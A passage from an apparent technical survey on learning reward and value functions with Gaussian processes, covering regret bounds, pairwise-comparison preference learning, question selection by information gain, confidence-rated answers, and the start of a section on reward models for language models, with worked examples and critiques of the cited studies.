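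The main difficulty in the proof is that the optimal value function is not a GP, even though the rewards and transitions are. The value of an action includes $V(f(x, u))$, where $f$ is the uncertain transition function, and a nonlinear function of a Gaussian variable is generally not Gaussian. Bayrooti and colleagues get around this by assuming that $V$ is smooth. If its slope is at most $g$ and its curvature at most $c$, and the predicted next state has standard deviation $s$, then the error in the next state's value is at most

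$$g\,\beta s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,\beta^2 s^2,$$

where $\beta$ is the multiplier for intervals that hold everywhere at once with high probability. A small error about the next state then causes only a small error in value. Near a cliff edge it would not, since a few centimetres can separate a good outcome from a disaster.

The optimal value function can have kinks even when rewards and transitions are smooth. It is a maximum over actions, and maxima tend to have kinks where two actions tie for best. In a corridor with an exit at each end, for instance, the value has a kink where the better exit changes.

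The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the true reward and transition functions come from the agent's own GP prior, with a known kernel. The next state must be a fixed function of the current state and action, which rules out the random transitions that motivated the 2005 noise model. Each episode begins from a fresh starting state, so no mistake can ruin later episodes, unlike in the setting that Plaut and colleagues study.

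Bayrooti and colleagues first ran experiments where these assumptions hold, using 200 environments drawn from GPs, each with 1,000 episodes of 20 steps. Regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. As the theory predicts, it was lowest with the squared-exponential kernel and highest with the roughest Matérn kernel. They then tried two navigation tasks where the assumptions fail, one in open space and one in a maze, with a reward that jumped from −0.01 to 1 within a short distance of the goal. Regret still grew more slowly than the number of episodes, but the order of the kernels reversed. The squared-exponential kernel, which has the best guarantee, did worse than the Matérn kernels in these environments, which were rougher than it assumes.

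## Teaching a robot from pairwise comparisons

A robot can learn from rewards only if somebody supplies them, and people find it hard to put numbers on behaviour. Few passengers could score a lane change from 0 to 100 and keep to the same scale an hour later, but most could watch two lane changes and say which they preferred. The robot then has to use these comparisons to infer the value function, which here is the reward underlying the person's choices.

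People could also show the robot what to do, but an arm with many joints is difficult to steer by hand, and a demonstration may not show what the person wants. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites research which found that people prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

Each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so a robot that can ask only a few dozen questions needs to choose them well. To do so, it needs to know where it is uncertain.

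### What comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to the value of every option changes no preference, so comparisons can't determine the zero point. If someone would rather the robot chipped a plate than cracked a window, that preference doesn't show whether chipping a plate is acceptable. One remedy is to include an option whose acceptability is already known, such as doing nothing.

If people never make mistakes, their comparisons also can't determine the scale of the values, only their order. An assumption about noise makes the scale partly recoverable, because people should contradict themselves more often when two options are close in value.

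### The probit likelihood

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, start from an ideal person who picks $v$ over $u$ whenever $f(v) \geq f(u)$. They then add independent Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each value at the moment of choice. The difference between the two noise terms has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the probability of choosing $v$ is

$$P(v \succ u \mid f) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(v) - f(u)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

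where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. This is the probit likelihood. A person chooses the better option 50% of the time if the two values are equal, 84% of the time if they differ by $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and 98% of the time if they differ by twice that.

Doubling both $\sigma$ and every value leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the values are measured in units of the noise. As a result, we can't tell from the comparisons whether someone has strong preferences but answers carelessly or has weak preferences but answers carefully.

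### The Laplace approximation, step by step

With ratings, the prior and the likelihood were both Gaussian, so the posterior was too. With comparisons, the likelihood is an S-shaped curve. Multiplying a Gaussian prior by this curve removes most of the probability on one side and little on the other, so the posterior is lopsided and therefore not Gaussian.

Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation to replace this posterior with a Gaussian. Let $K$ be the kernel matrix of the compared options, $f$ the vector of their values, and $z_k$ the argument of $\Phi$ for comparison $k$.

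1. Write down the negative logarithm of the posterior, leaving out constants:

$$S(f) = -\sum_k \log \Phi(z_k) + \tfrac{1}{2} f^\top K^{-1} f.$$

2. Find the $f$ that minimises $S$. Both terms are convex, so the posterior has a single peak, and Newton's method can find it by repeatedly fitting a quadratic and jumping to its minimum. Call the peak $\hat f$ and use it as the mean.

3. Calculate $W$, the matrix of second derivatives of the first term at $\hat f$. It measures how sharply the answers constrain the values. The approximate posterior covariance is $(K^{-1} + W)^{-1}$.

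4. Carry the result over to options that nobody has compared. With $k_*$ now a matrix that has one column for each of two new options, and $K_*$ their prior covariance, the means are $k_*^\top K^{-1} \hat f$ and the covariance is $K_* - k_*^\top (I + WK)^{-1} W k_*$.

5. Predict the answer to a new question. If the two means differ by $\Delta$ and the difference between the values has posterior variance $g$, the person will choose the first option with probability $\Phi\left(\Delta/\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + g}\right)$.

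The same approximation also estimates the marginal likelihood, which is used to fit the length-scale and the noise. Computation time grows as the cube of the number of distinct options but depends much less on the number of comparisons. This helps because even a few options form many pairs.

Take the smallest possible case. Options A and B have independent values with prior mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, so that $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$. The person chooses A once. The peak is at 0.38 for A and −0.38 for B. This posterior is simple enough to calculate exactly, which shows how much the approximation loses:

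| | Exact | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between A and B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Chance that A really is better | 80% | 77% |
| Chance of the same answer if asked again | 73% | 70% |

The approximation underestimates the gap because the peak of a lopsided distribution isn't at its mean. The answer provides no information about the sum of the two values, so the sum keeps its prior variance of 2, and the standard deviation of A's own value falls only from 1 to 0.88.

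In GP regression on ratings, the variance depended on which actions the person rated, not on the ratings themselves. With comparisons, it also depends on the answers. Suppose the person compares A and B twice. If they choose A both times, the Laplace approximation gives a gap of 1.06 with a standard deviation of 0.91. If they choose A and then B, it gives a gap of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.75. The contradictory answers make the robot more certain about the gap because, under this model, they most likely mean that the two options are nearly equal. This inference is reasonable if the person is wavering, but not if they changed their mind between the two answers.

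Researchers who use Laplace's method for comparisons do so for speed, since more accurate methods exist. Expectation propagation adjusts a Gaussian factor for each answer in turn, and Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, found it better than Laplace's method on the closely related problem of two-class classification. Benavoli samples from the exact posterior, which belongs to a known family, the skew Gaussian processes.

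### A reference trajectory

Bıyık and colleagues use this method to learn what people want from a robot. Each input is a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions, described by a short list of features. For a car, the features might be its speed and its distance from the nearest other car.

To settle the zero point, they pick an arbitrary reference trajectory $r$ and fix its reward at 0. They build this into the kernel. Starting from a squared-exponential kernel $k$ with prior variance 1, they use

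$$k_r(a, b) = k(a, b) - k(a, r)\,k(b, r),$$

which is the covariance that remains after a noiseless rating of 0 for the reference. The uncertainty is zero at the reference and rises to its full prior value far away from it.

Setting the reward to zero at $r$ does affect the prior, although Bıyık and colleagues argue that it adds no assumption because any reward function can be shifted to be zero there without changing a single preference. If trajectories are all far from the reference and from one another, then before any answers, the difference in reward between two of them has variance 2, but the difference between one of them and the reference has variance 1. Under the prior, rewards therefore tend to differ less from the reference's reward than from one another.

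### Choosing the question that teaches the most

Chu and Ghahramani had suggested choosing questions by expected information gain but left it for future work. Bıyık and colleagues carry it out. The information gain is the amount by which an answer $q$ is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the reward function $f$, and one can write it as a difference between two entropies:

$$I(f; q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_f\left[H(q \mid f)\right].$$

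Entropy measures unpredictability, and for a question with two answers it runs from 0 bits (the answer is certain) to 1 bit (a coin flip). The term $H(q)$ is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward function exactly, because the person answers inconsistently. A question scores highly only if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it reliably.

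For a GP there is a convenient approximation. With $\Delta$ and $g$ as before, $h(p)$ for the entropy of an event with probability $p$, and $c = \pi \ln(2)\,\sigma^2$,

$$I \approx h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + g}}\right)\right) - \sqrt{\frac{c}{c + g}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2(c + g)}\right).$$

In both versions of the paper, the last term has $\sigma$ where the probit model implies $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and the formula here corrects this. With the printed formula, a question about two trajectories whose rewards are already known exactly and differ by $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ would score 0.23 bits, although the robot could learn nothing from the answer.

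With $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$ again, four possible questions score as follows:

| Question | Mean gap | Standard deviation of gap | Robot's uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Person's expected inconsistency (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trajectory against itself | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two trajectories known to be about equal | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
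| One trajectory known to be much better | 3 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Two unfamiliar trajectories | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

A robot that always asked the question whose answer it found hardest to predict would rate three of these questions equally, including the pointless one that compares a trajectory with itself. Some earlier methods for choosing questions could produce that comparison. Choosing questions by information gain avoids both it and the question with an obvious answer.

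Under this formula, though, a question is hard only when the two options have nearly equal value. A choice between a fast route past a school and a slow one past a hospital might be hard because the considerations are so different, and the model cannot represent that.

### Simulated drivers, tossers and swimmers

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on simulated people before real ones. In one environment, a car reacts to another car cutting in front, and in another, a robot hits a falling capsule towards baskets. The journal version, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), adds a swimming robot with ten features, which are averages of its measurements and motor commands. Each simulated person had a true reward that was either linear or quadratic in the features, and answered up to 200 questions with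 probit noise.

When the true reward was quadratic, the GP predicted answers better than a linear reward model that also chose its own questions. When the true reward was linear, the GP caught up with the linear model for the car and the capsule but was still behind for the swimmer after 200 questions. A flexible model needs more data when there are more features. Choosing questions by information gain also worked better than choosing them at random in all three environments.

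The second result depends on which trajectories are used for testing. Most randomly generated trajectories are dull. For example, a car shuffles back and forth, or a robot misses the capsule. Bıyık and colleagues therefore selected test trajectories that were well spread out in feature space. They note that on a test set full of dull trajectories, random questions can look as good as chosen ones, or better. The chosen questions improve the robot's knowledge of unusual behaviour, which is useful if the robot will later choose from the whole range of behaviours.

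Often the robot needs to find only the best trajectory, not the whole reward function. Choosing questions by information gain then wastes some of them on clearly bad trajectories, because learning exactly how bad they are also counts as information. In the journal version, a variant of the method fixes one of the two trajectories as the current favourite and searches only for the most informative trajectory to compare with it. In 50 simulated runs per environment, with true rewards drawn from the GP prior, this variant came closest to the best trajectory early on for the car and the swimmer. For the car, the original method later overtook it, presumably because the variant sometimes neglected a region whose reward it had wrongly estimated to be low.

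Thompson sampling, which compared the previously preferred trajectory with the best one under a sampled reward function, did worse than both for the car and eventually for the swimmer. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that it tends to compare trajectories of similar value, so the answers are mostly noise. But it was much faster, taking less than 0.01 seconds per question, compared with 0.12 seconds when one trajectory was fixed and about 83 seconds when searching 1,000 stored trajectories for the most informative pair.

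### The mini-golf study

Ten people aged 19 to 28 then taught a real robot arm to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person privately gave the eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, and had to learn the reward as a function of those two numbers.

Each person answered 50 questions of the form "which of these two shots do you prefer?". Fifteen were selected using the GP with information gain, 15 using a linear model, and 15 were random questions used to train a second GP. The other five were random test questions. The robot mixed the questions so that nobody could tell which method each one came from. Afterwards it played the best shot according to each of the three learned rewards, in random order, and the person rated each shot from 1 to 9.

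| Method (15 questions each) | Test answers predicted correctly | Average rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| GP, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| GP, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The differences between the first row and the other two were statistically significant at $p < 0.05$ for both measures. The linear model could not represent a preference for a target in the middle, because a reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme, such as the hardest shot as far to the left as possible. The comparison between the two GPs is more informative about the value of uncertainty, because only the questions differed.

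That evidence is encouraging but limited. Ten people answered five test questions each, and of those 50 answers, the GP with chosen questions predicted 37 and the others 31. The final ratings are more persuasive because they measure what the robot would do. The study supports using the GP's uncertainty to rank questions, but it did not check whether the GP's intervals or predicted probabilities were calibrated.

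The task also suited the method, because it had only two features and the participants had written down a fixed score for every target before they began. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that someone usually has to design the features by hand, because GP regression takes a lot of computation when there are many. They also acknowledge that too many comparisons would make the calculations too slow.

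### Learning from earlier users

Earlier users' answers to similar questions can help a system learn a new user's preferences. In *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Guo and Sanner put a GP over pairs of a user and an item, with a kernel that multiplies the similarity of the users by the similarity of the items. They tested it on 5,000 people in Japan who had ranked ten types of sushi, describing each person by age, sex and region. After fitting the kernel to a sample of only 50 earlier users, the system recommended better sushi to new users than two methods that asked the same number of questions but treated every user separately. It chose each question by how much it expected the answer to improve the recommendation, which avoids questions about sushi the user is unlikely to want. The same system did worse with default kernel settings, so learning the similarities helped.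 The kernel's weakness is that it makes the values of two people with the same recorded features perfectly correlated, so the model treats any disagreement between them as noise.

### Learning from demonstrations

GPs can also learn a reward from demonstrations (inverse reinforcement learning). *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, by Levine, Popović and Koltun, assumes that the probability of a demonstrated path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so an expert makes few serious mistakes but chooses almost at random between paths with similar rewards. The algorithm looks for the reward values and kernel settings that best explain the paths, and the kernel settings also show which features matter. On a 32 by 32 grid with a nonlinear reward, 16 demonstrations of eight steps each were enough to learn a reward that led to behaviour as good as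 the true reward did, including in new grids. To make the calculation feasible, the algorithm optimises the reward at a limited set of states and treats the GP's prediction everywhere else as exact. It therefore returns the most likely reward function with no measure of uncertainty, so a robot that relied on it would have no signal for when to ask a question.

### When choosing questions stops helping

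Unlike mini-golf scores, moral preferences may change while the robot is learning them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) argues that choosing questions based on earlier answers relies on the assumptions that preferences are stable, that the model can represent them, and that there isn't much noise.

A related study found evidence that these assumptions can fail. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in ten daily sessions of 60 comparisons. For many participants, the weight they gave to features such as a patient's dependants or years of waiting shifted considerably from one session to the next. On some comparisons that appeared in every session, participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, and more often on those they found difficult.

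Keswani and colleagues simulated people with these problems. A typical simulated person gave each option a weighted sum of between 3 and 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. One method for choosing questions used a GP and information gain, much as Bıyık and colleagues do, another picked the questions closest to its current decision boundary, and a third picked at random. All three then fitted the same kind of linear model to the answers, so that only the questions differed. The results for the GP method were:

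| Problem | Chosen questions compared with random ones |
|---|---|
| Preferences change, 5 features | Usually ahead again within 10 to 20 questions of the change |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Often no better, sometimes worse |
| Person follows if-then rules that a linear model can't express | Slightly better at most |
| Person uses features the model lacks | Advantage shrinks as more features are missing |
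| Noise in each answer | Better, even with a lot of noise |
| Weights vary from one question to the next | About the same, except with very little variation |

The last two rows compare noise in each answer with variation in the weights themselves. The probit model assumes noise in each answer, so the robot can allow for it and avoid close comparisons. If the weights vary, an answer may be unreliable even when the two options are far apart on average, and the information gain calculation doesn't account for that.

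If a person's preferences change during teaching, learning suffers more when the robot chooses its questions than when it asks random ones, because it bases each choice on earlier answers. After 30 answers, the robot has narrowed its questions to what it still doesn't know about the old preferences, and those questions may not reveal the new ones.

In most of the unfavourable conditions, the chosen questions did about as well as random ones, so these results aren't a general case against choosing questions. A GP with a nonlinear kernel could also learn if-then rules that the linear model could not, although no kernel can recover a missing feature. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to older answers when preferences are likely to shift. However, the simulated people are much simpler than real ones, and nobody knows in advance how unstable a given person's views will be. Repeating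 a few questions at intervals would provide some evidence, but it would leave fewer questions for teaching the robot something new.

### Neural reward models

Many robots now use neural networks as reward models, and a network has far too many weights for the calculations above. A Gaussian posterior over 5,000 weights needs a covariance matrix with 25 million entries, and 5,000 is tiny for a network. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a Gaussian posterior but confine it to a small part of the space of weights. Their method works as follows:

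1. Train the network on a few comparisons (eight in the main experiments) and record its weights along the way.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the weights varied most during this training. From then on, the weights can move only along these directions, so the covariance matrix has 40,000 entries.
3. Choose a question by information gain, using 100 networks sampled from the posterior.
4. Update the posterior with an extended Kalman filter, a technique from navigation that replaces a curved relationship with a straight line around the current estimate. Here the curved relationship is between the weights and the probability of each answer.
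5. Repeat from step 3. The method needs only the newest answer for each update, whereas most alternatives retrain on all of them.

Near the current estimate, the learned reward is a weighted sum of 200 features with Gaussian weights, so it is approximately a GP with a linear kernel. The posterior has no uncertainty in directions outside those 200, just as it has none about a feature that nobody included, so it can't reveal errors there.

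Zhou and Biyik compared the method with four other ways of representing a network's uncertainty, on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each. They again simulated the person, this time with a logistic curve in place of $\Phi$ (the Bradley–Terry model), and measured how quickly each method learned to assign high probability to the answers in a test set. The new method learned significantly faster than an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network) and a Laplace approximation over the whole network. It learned about as fast as a method that runs a long random simulation over the network's last layer ($p = 0.064$), but took 12 minutes instead of 780.

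The evidence for choosing questions is weaker in these experiments than in mini-golf. With the new method, questions chosen by information gain were not significantly better than random ones ($p = 0.077$). They helped the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and the last-layer method, but not dropout. Two simpler rules, choosing the pair on which the sampled networks disagree most or the pair whose answer is least predictable, also gave the new method no advantage over random questions. The new method's lead therefore comes mostly from learning well from whatever answers it gets.

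Zhou and Biyik measured calibration using the predicted probabilities of the answers. The new method had the smallest average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency. It came second to the ensemble on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which also rewards decisive predictions. These results come from one task and three random seeds. They cover answers rather than rewards, so a model could do well on familiar pairs and still be badly wrong about the value of a trajectory unlike any in the test set. Part of the uncertainty was set by hand, and performance was sensitive to the chosen noise levels.

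None of the comparisons included an ordinary GP, so they don't show which approach would do better on a problem small enough for both. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their method would work on reward models as large as today's general-purpose AI models. When they used answers from crowd workers instead of a simulated person, none of the five methods predicted the answers well. The workers disagreed with one another, and a single Gaussian posterior centred on one reward function cannot represent people who want different things.

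## Using people's own confidence to correct the robot's uncertainty

When a person chooses between two trajectories, the robot receives the same single bit whether the person is certain or nearly guessing. *Towards Uncertainty Unification* (Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell, 2025) illustrates the problem with a robot that carries coffee across a desk. One route passes over Alice's keyboard and the other over her headphones. She values both, so she picks the headphones route only hesitantly. A robot that records only her choice may learn to carry coffee over headphones, even though she would prefer a route that avoids both.

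Their method, uncertainty-unified preference learning (UUPL), also asks Alice how confident she is. It uses her reply to decide how much to trust her choice, and then to rescale the GP's variance, which they consider inadequate. The value function is still the reward behind a person's choices. *Efficient preference learning with pairwise continuous observations and Gaussian Processes* had already let people state their degree of preference on a continuous scale instead of only choosing.

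### The 19°C example

Peng and colleagues illustrate the fault with a person's preferred room temperature. The person compares 19°C with every whole-number temperature from 10 to 26°C. The uncertainty should be lowest at 19°C, because that temperature appears in every comparison and most others appear in only one. In Peng and colleagues' plots, however, Chu and Ghahramani's method has zero variance at every compared temperature, Benavoli's has high variance everywhere, and Bıyık and colleagues' has zero variance at 17°C, the arbitrary reference point.

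The first of these patterns doesn't follow from Chu and Ghahramani's formulas. Suppose the temperatures have unrelated values with prior variance 1, the noise is as in the earlier examples ($\sqrt{2}\,\sigma = 1$), and 19°C wins half of its 16 comparisons with other temperatures. The standard Laplace approximation then gives a standard deviation of 0.39 at 19°C and 0.82 at each of the others, which is the pattern Peng and colleagues want.

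An algebra error might explain the zeros. The standard method subtracts $k_*^\top (K + W^{-1})^{-1} k_*$ from the prior variance, but Peng and colleagues print $k_*^\top (K^{-1} + W)^{-1} k_*$, which may be only a misprint. For two unrelated options that nobody has compared yet, the printed formula gives each a variance of 0 instead of 1. After one answer, it gives 0.23 instead of 0.77, so the variance rises with more information.

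The other two patterns are real, but they aren't necessarily faults. Comparisons determine only differences in value, so the variance of each temperature's value can stay high everywhere even when the GP has little uncertainty about the differences. Fixing the reward at 17°C to zero makes the variance at every other temperature measure uncertainty about its difference in reward from 17°C. A robot choosing between two temperatures needs the variance of the difference between their values, which none of these plots shows.

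### Confidence as a noise level

With each choice, the person picks one of four levels: very confident, confident, uncertain or very uncertain. Each level has its own noise scale $u$, which replaces $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ in the probit likelihood:

$$P(\text{choose option 1}) = \Phi\left(\frac{R_1 - R_2}{u}\right),$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards of the two options. If option 1 is better by 1, the person chooses it with probability 0.98 at $u = 0.5$ and 0.69 at $u = 2$. The more confident the answer, the more strongly it counts as evidence.

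The table extends the earlier example of a single answer about two unrelated options, where $u$ was 1, to two other noise scales:

| Noise scale $u$ | Chance of choosing an option that is better by 1 | Mean gap, exact | Mean gap, Laplace | Standard deviation of gap, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 69% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

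The exact mean gap falls steadily as $u$ rises, as desired. The Laplace version rises and then falls because it uses the peak of the posterior. When $u$ is close to zero, the answer implies only that the gap is positive, and the most probable positive gap under the prior is tiny. Peng and colleagues therefore use only the falling part of the curve. By default, they choose $u$ to produce the largest gap for "very confident", two thirds of that gap for "confident", one third for "uncertain", and a gap of 0.001 for "very uncertain".

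For the two options in the table, this rule gives noise scales of about 0.9, 2.7, 6 and 1,600. The last, for "very uncertain", is so large that the answer has practically no effect on the GP. Yet Peng and colleagues take "very uncertain" to mean that the options are nearly indistinguishable, which is useful information. If earlier answers had led the robot to wrongly rate one option much higher, a "very uncertain" reply would not correct it.

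The last column shows that the noise scale also changes the variance, so a hesitant answer automatically leaves more uncertainty about the gap than a confident one does.

### Dividing the variance by a mixture

UUPL adjusts the variance anyway. Each comparison $i$, between options $a_i$ and $b_i$, places a bell-shaped bump on each of them, and a confident answer makes taller bumps. The sum is

$$G(x) = 1 + \sum_i w_i\left[\mathcal{N}(x; a_i, s^2) + \mathcal{N}(x; b_i, s^2)\right],$$

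where $s$ is the width of the bumps and $w_i$ is a positive weight that depends on the stated confidence. This is a Gaussian mixture plus 1. UUPL then divides the GP's standard deviation at $x$ by $G(x)$, and the covariance of two options by the product of their $G$ values. Peng and colleagues call the resulting variance tuning-free, but they set the weights by trial.

Since $G$ is never below 1, the variance of an option's value can only shrink. Even a "very uncertain" answer shrinks it a little. If the original intervals were calibrated and $G = 2$ at some option, the new 90% interval is half as wide and contains the true value only 59% of the time.

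More data makes this worse. Having four times as many answers about the same options roughly halves both the typical error and the ordinary standard deviation. But $G$ also grows in proportion to the number of answers, so once $G$ is well above 1, the rescaled standard deviation falls to about an eighth of its previous value.

After rescaling, the covariances still form a valid covariance matrix, the correlations are unchanged, and $G$ returns to 1 far from the compared options. But the rescaled variance is no longer the posterior variance under the stated prior and likelihood, so it isn't guaranteed to be calibrated even if every assumption about the person holds. Peng and colleagues don't prove any other calibration guarantee, but argue that the rescaled variance is more interpretable and useful.

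The rescaling can also distort the uncertainty about differences. Suppose many answers have determined the gap between A and B exactly but not their common level, so each has a standard deviation of 0.71 and their correlation is 1. If A has been in more comparisons, with $G = 4$ against B's $G = 2$, the rescaling raises the standard deviation of the gap from 0 to 0.18. The rule for choosing questions uses this standard deviation, so it may waste a question on a gap that earlier answers have determined.

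### What "confident" means to each user

One person may say "confident" about a small preference, while another reserves the word for large ones. UUPL's calibration step shows the user a known function, such as comfort at each temperature, and asks them to pretend that its values are their own. For each of 50 pairs of inputs, the user states how confident they would be. The program averages the gaps that the user labelled "confident", expresses the average as a fraction of the function's range, and picks the $u$ that produces the same fraction of the largest Laplace gap. It does the same for the other levels. (The printed formula also subtracts the function's minimum from the average gap, which makes sense only if that minimum is zero.)

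In the two-option example, a user whose "confident" gaps average 60% of the range gets $u = 3.1$, and a user whose gaps average 30% gets $u = 6.7$. The word "confident" therefore changes the robot's estimates more when it comes from the first user.

This calibration aligns people's use of words, but unlike statistical calibration, it doesn't measure how often they are wrong. If $u = 3.1$ were statistically correct, a "confident" user would choose the better of two options that differ by 1 only 63% of the time. Nobody checked this rate, and the calibration session couldn't have revealed it, because the user works from values supplied in advance. The session also doesn't test the GP's intervals.

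### Three simulated tasks

Peng and colleagues compared UUPL with the three earlier methods on a temperature preference, a map of how important each part of a table is, and a driving task with four features. They ran each task six times, with 50 comparisons per run for the first two and 100 for driving. The scores are correlations between the learned mean and the true function:

| Task | Chu and Ghahramani | Benavoli | Bıyık and colleagues | UUPL |
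|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Table | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Driving | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

UUPL also learned faster. On the table task, it reached a correlation of 0.7 after 5 comparisons, while the better baselines took about 30. On the driving task, it took 32 comparisons to reach the same correlation, versus 62.

These gains are large, but UUPL received more information than the baselines. A choice with four confidence levels has eight possible answers, or up to three bits, while the baselines got one bit per question. The program also calculated the simulated person's confidence from the true difference in reward, so that person was never confident and wrong. The results show that accurate reports of confidence are valuable, but not that people give accurate reports. A correlation with the posterior mean also provides no evidence about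 the variance.

An ablation study on the table task removed the noise scales, the mixture or both. Each part helped by itself, and the full method did best. The mixture made accuracy rise faster, but results still varied widely between runs until the noise scales were added. Since the mixture doesn't enter the formula for the mean, it must have helped by changing which questions the robot asked. That doesn't show that the variance was the right size, because a variance that is far too small can still be a good guide to the next question. The study also didn't try a mixture with equal weights, which would have shown whether confidence mattered here or whether it was enough to steer the robot away from options it had already asked about.

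### Eight users and two robots

Eight people then tried three versions: Bıyık and colleagues' method without confidence, UUPL with the default noise scales, and UUPL with scales calibrated to each user. Each person tried every version three times, with 20 comparisons each time.

In the first study, the participants again pretended that a given function was their own. In the second, a robot arm carried coffee across a table of objects, slowing down where the variance was high. In the third, a mobile robot fetched an apple, choosing how close to pass to some plants and a rack, and how fast to go. The participants rated the results:

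| What they rated | No confidence | Default scales | Calibrated scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned version of the given function | 5.5 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Learned map of the table | lower by at least 1 | lower by at least 1 | 7.0 |
| Coffee route and speed | lower by at least 1 | lower by at least 1 | 7.5 |
| Apple task, 20 comparisons | 5.3 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Apple task, extra comparisons allowed | 5.3 | about 7.5 | 8.6 |

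Calibrating to each person seems to matter more than asking about confidence. With the default scales, UUPL clearly outperformed the method without confidence only on the apple task. But calibration took 50 extra questions per person, and no version used those questions to learn the person's actual preferences. The extra questions would be more worthwhile if one calibration worked for many tasks, although Peng and colleagues warn that people may use the words differently from task to task.

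The last row is harder to interpret because the versions that improved also got more answers. The robot asked five more questions at a time until its overall variance had dropped far enough, and without confidence ratings it always stopped at 20. The extra questions more plausibly came from the noise scales, which keep the variance high after hesitant answers, than from the mixture. Peng and colleagues credit the mixture with making the variance a sensible signal for when to stop, but by their own formula it can only lower the variance and make the robot stop sooner.

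*Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) kept the noise scales and dropped the mixture. Thirteen people compared 40 pairs of vibrations from a game controller, rating their confidence from 1 to 5. The GP then correctly predicted 92.3% of their answers to four further comparisons each. This is encouraging after under 13 minutes of comparisons on average, but three of the four test questions compared the predicted favourite with a vibration that the GP ranked as the worst or middling. The study also had no version without confidence ratings, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

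### People who are confident and wrong

A confident mistake does more damage under UUPL than an ordinary one. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but the person picks B and says "very confident", with $u = 0.5$. The GP treats that answer as 43-to-1 evidence that B is better by 1 rather than A. A correct but hesitant answer, with $u = 2$, favours A by only 2.2 to 1, so it takes five of them to outweigh the mistake. Zhang and colleagues set $u = 0.01$ for "very sure", so the GP treats such an answer as nearly infallible, apart from a small allowance for other noise.

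The mixture makes the damage worse because confident answers shrink the variance most. If Alice misreads the picture of her desk and confidently marks the wrong spot as unimportant, the coffee robot will cross it at normal speed.

The remedy within this model is to set $u$ from error rates. If people who say "very confident" pick the worse of two options 20% of the time when the gap is 1, $u$ should be 1.2. Repeating some questions would show how often confident answers change, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes a person makes every time.

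Wu, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes*, treat the confidence rating as a second piece of evidence, about the size of the gap $|f(x_1) - f(x_2)|$, and don't use it to adjust the noise in the choice. Cut points divide the possible sizes into one interval per rating, and a rating becomes less likely the further the gap is from its interval. They fit the cut points to the data. With three ratings and cut points at 0.5 and 1, the lowest rating is about three times as likely when the gap is 0.25 as when it is 2. A hesitant answer is therefore evidence that two options are nearly equal, which UUPL can't express.

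A confident mistake also does less harm. A given confidence rating is equally likely whichever option is better, so choosing B in the example favours B by 5.3 to 1, however confident the person was. The variance is still an approximate posterior variance of a stated model.

Wu and colleagues used the Brier score to test their method's predictions of real answers that the GP hadn't seen. In one dataset, five people had judged which of two surfaces felt rougher and rated their confidence from 1 to 9. With 20 training answers per person, the ratings improved the predictions for four of the five. The exception was someone who gave ratings of 7 or higher 84% of the time, so the GP had little information for learning the cut points. Ratings also helped on 472 comparisons of robot gaits, although all of those came from one of the researchers.

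Rating one's confidence takes effort too. Wu and colleagues suggest asking for it only early on, when the GP is most uncertain.

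## Reward models for language models

Developers of language models also learn value functions from comparisons, but they use far more comparisons than a robot could ask one person to make. People or other language models compare two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns from tens or hundreds of thousands of these comparisons to score any answer. The value function is again the reward that explains the choices, and the reward model's scores replace human judgment while the language model trains.

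### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

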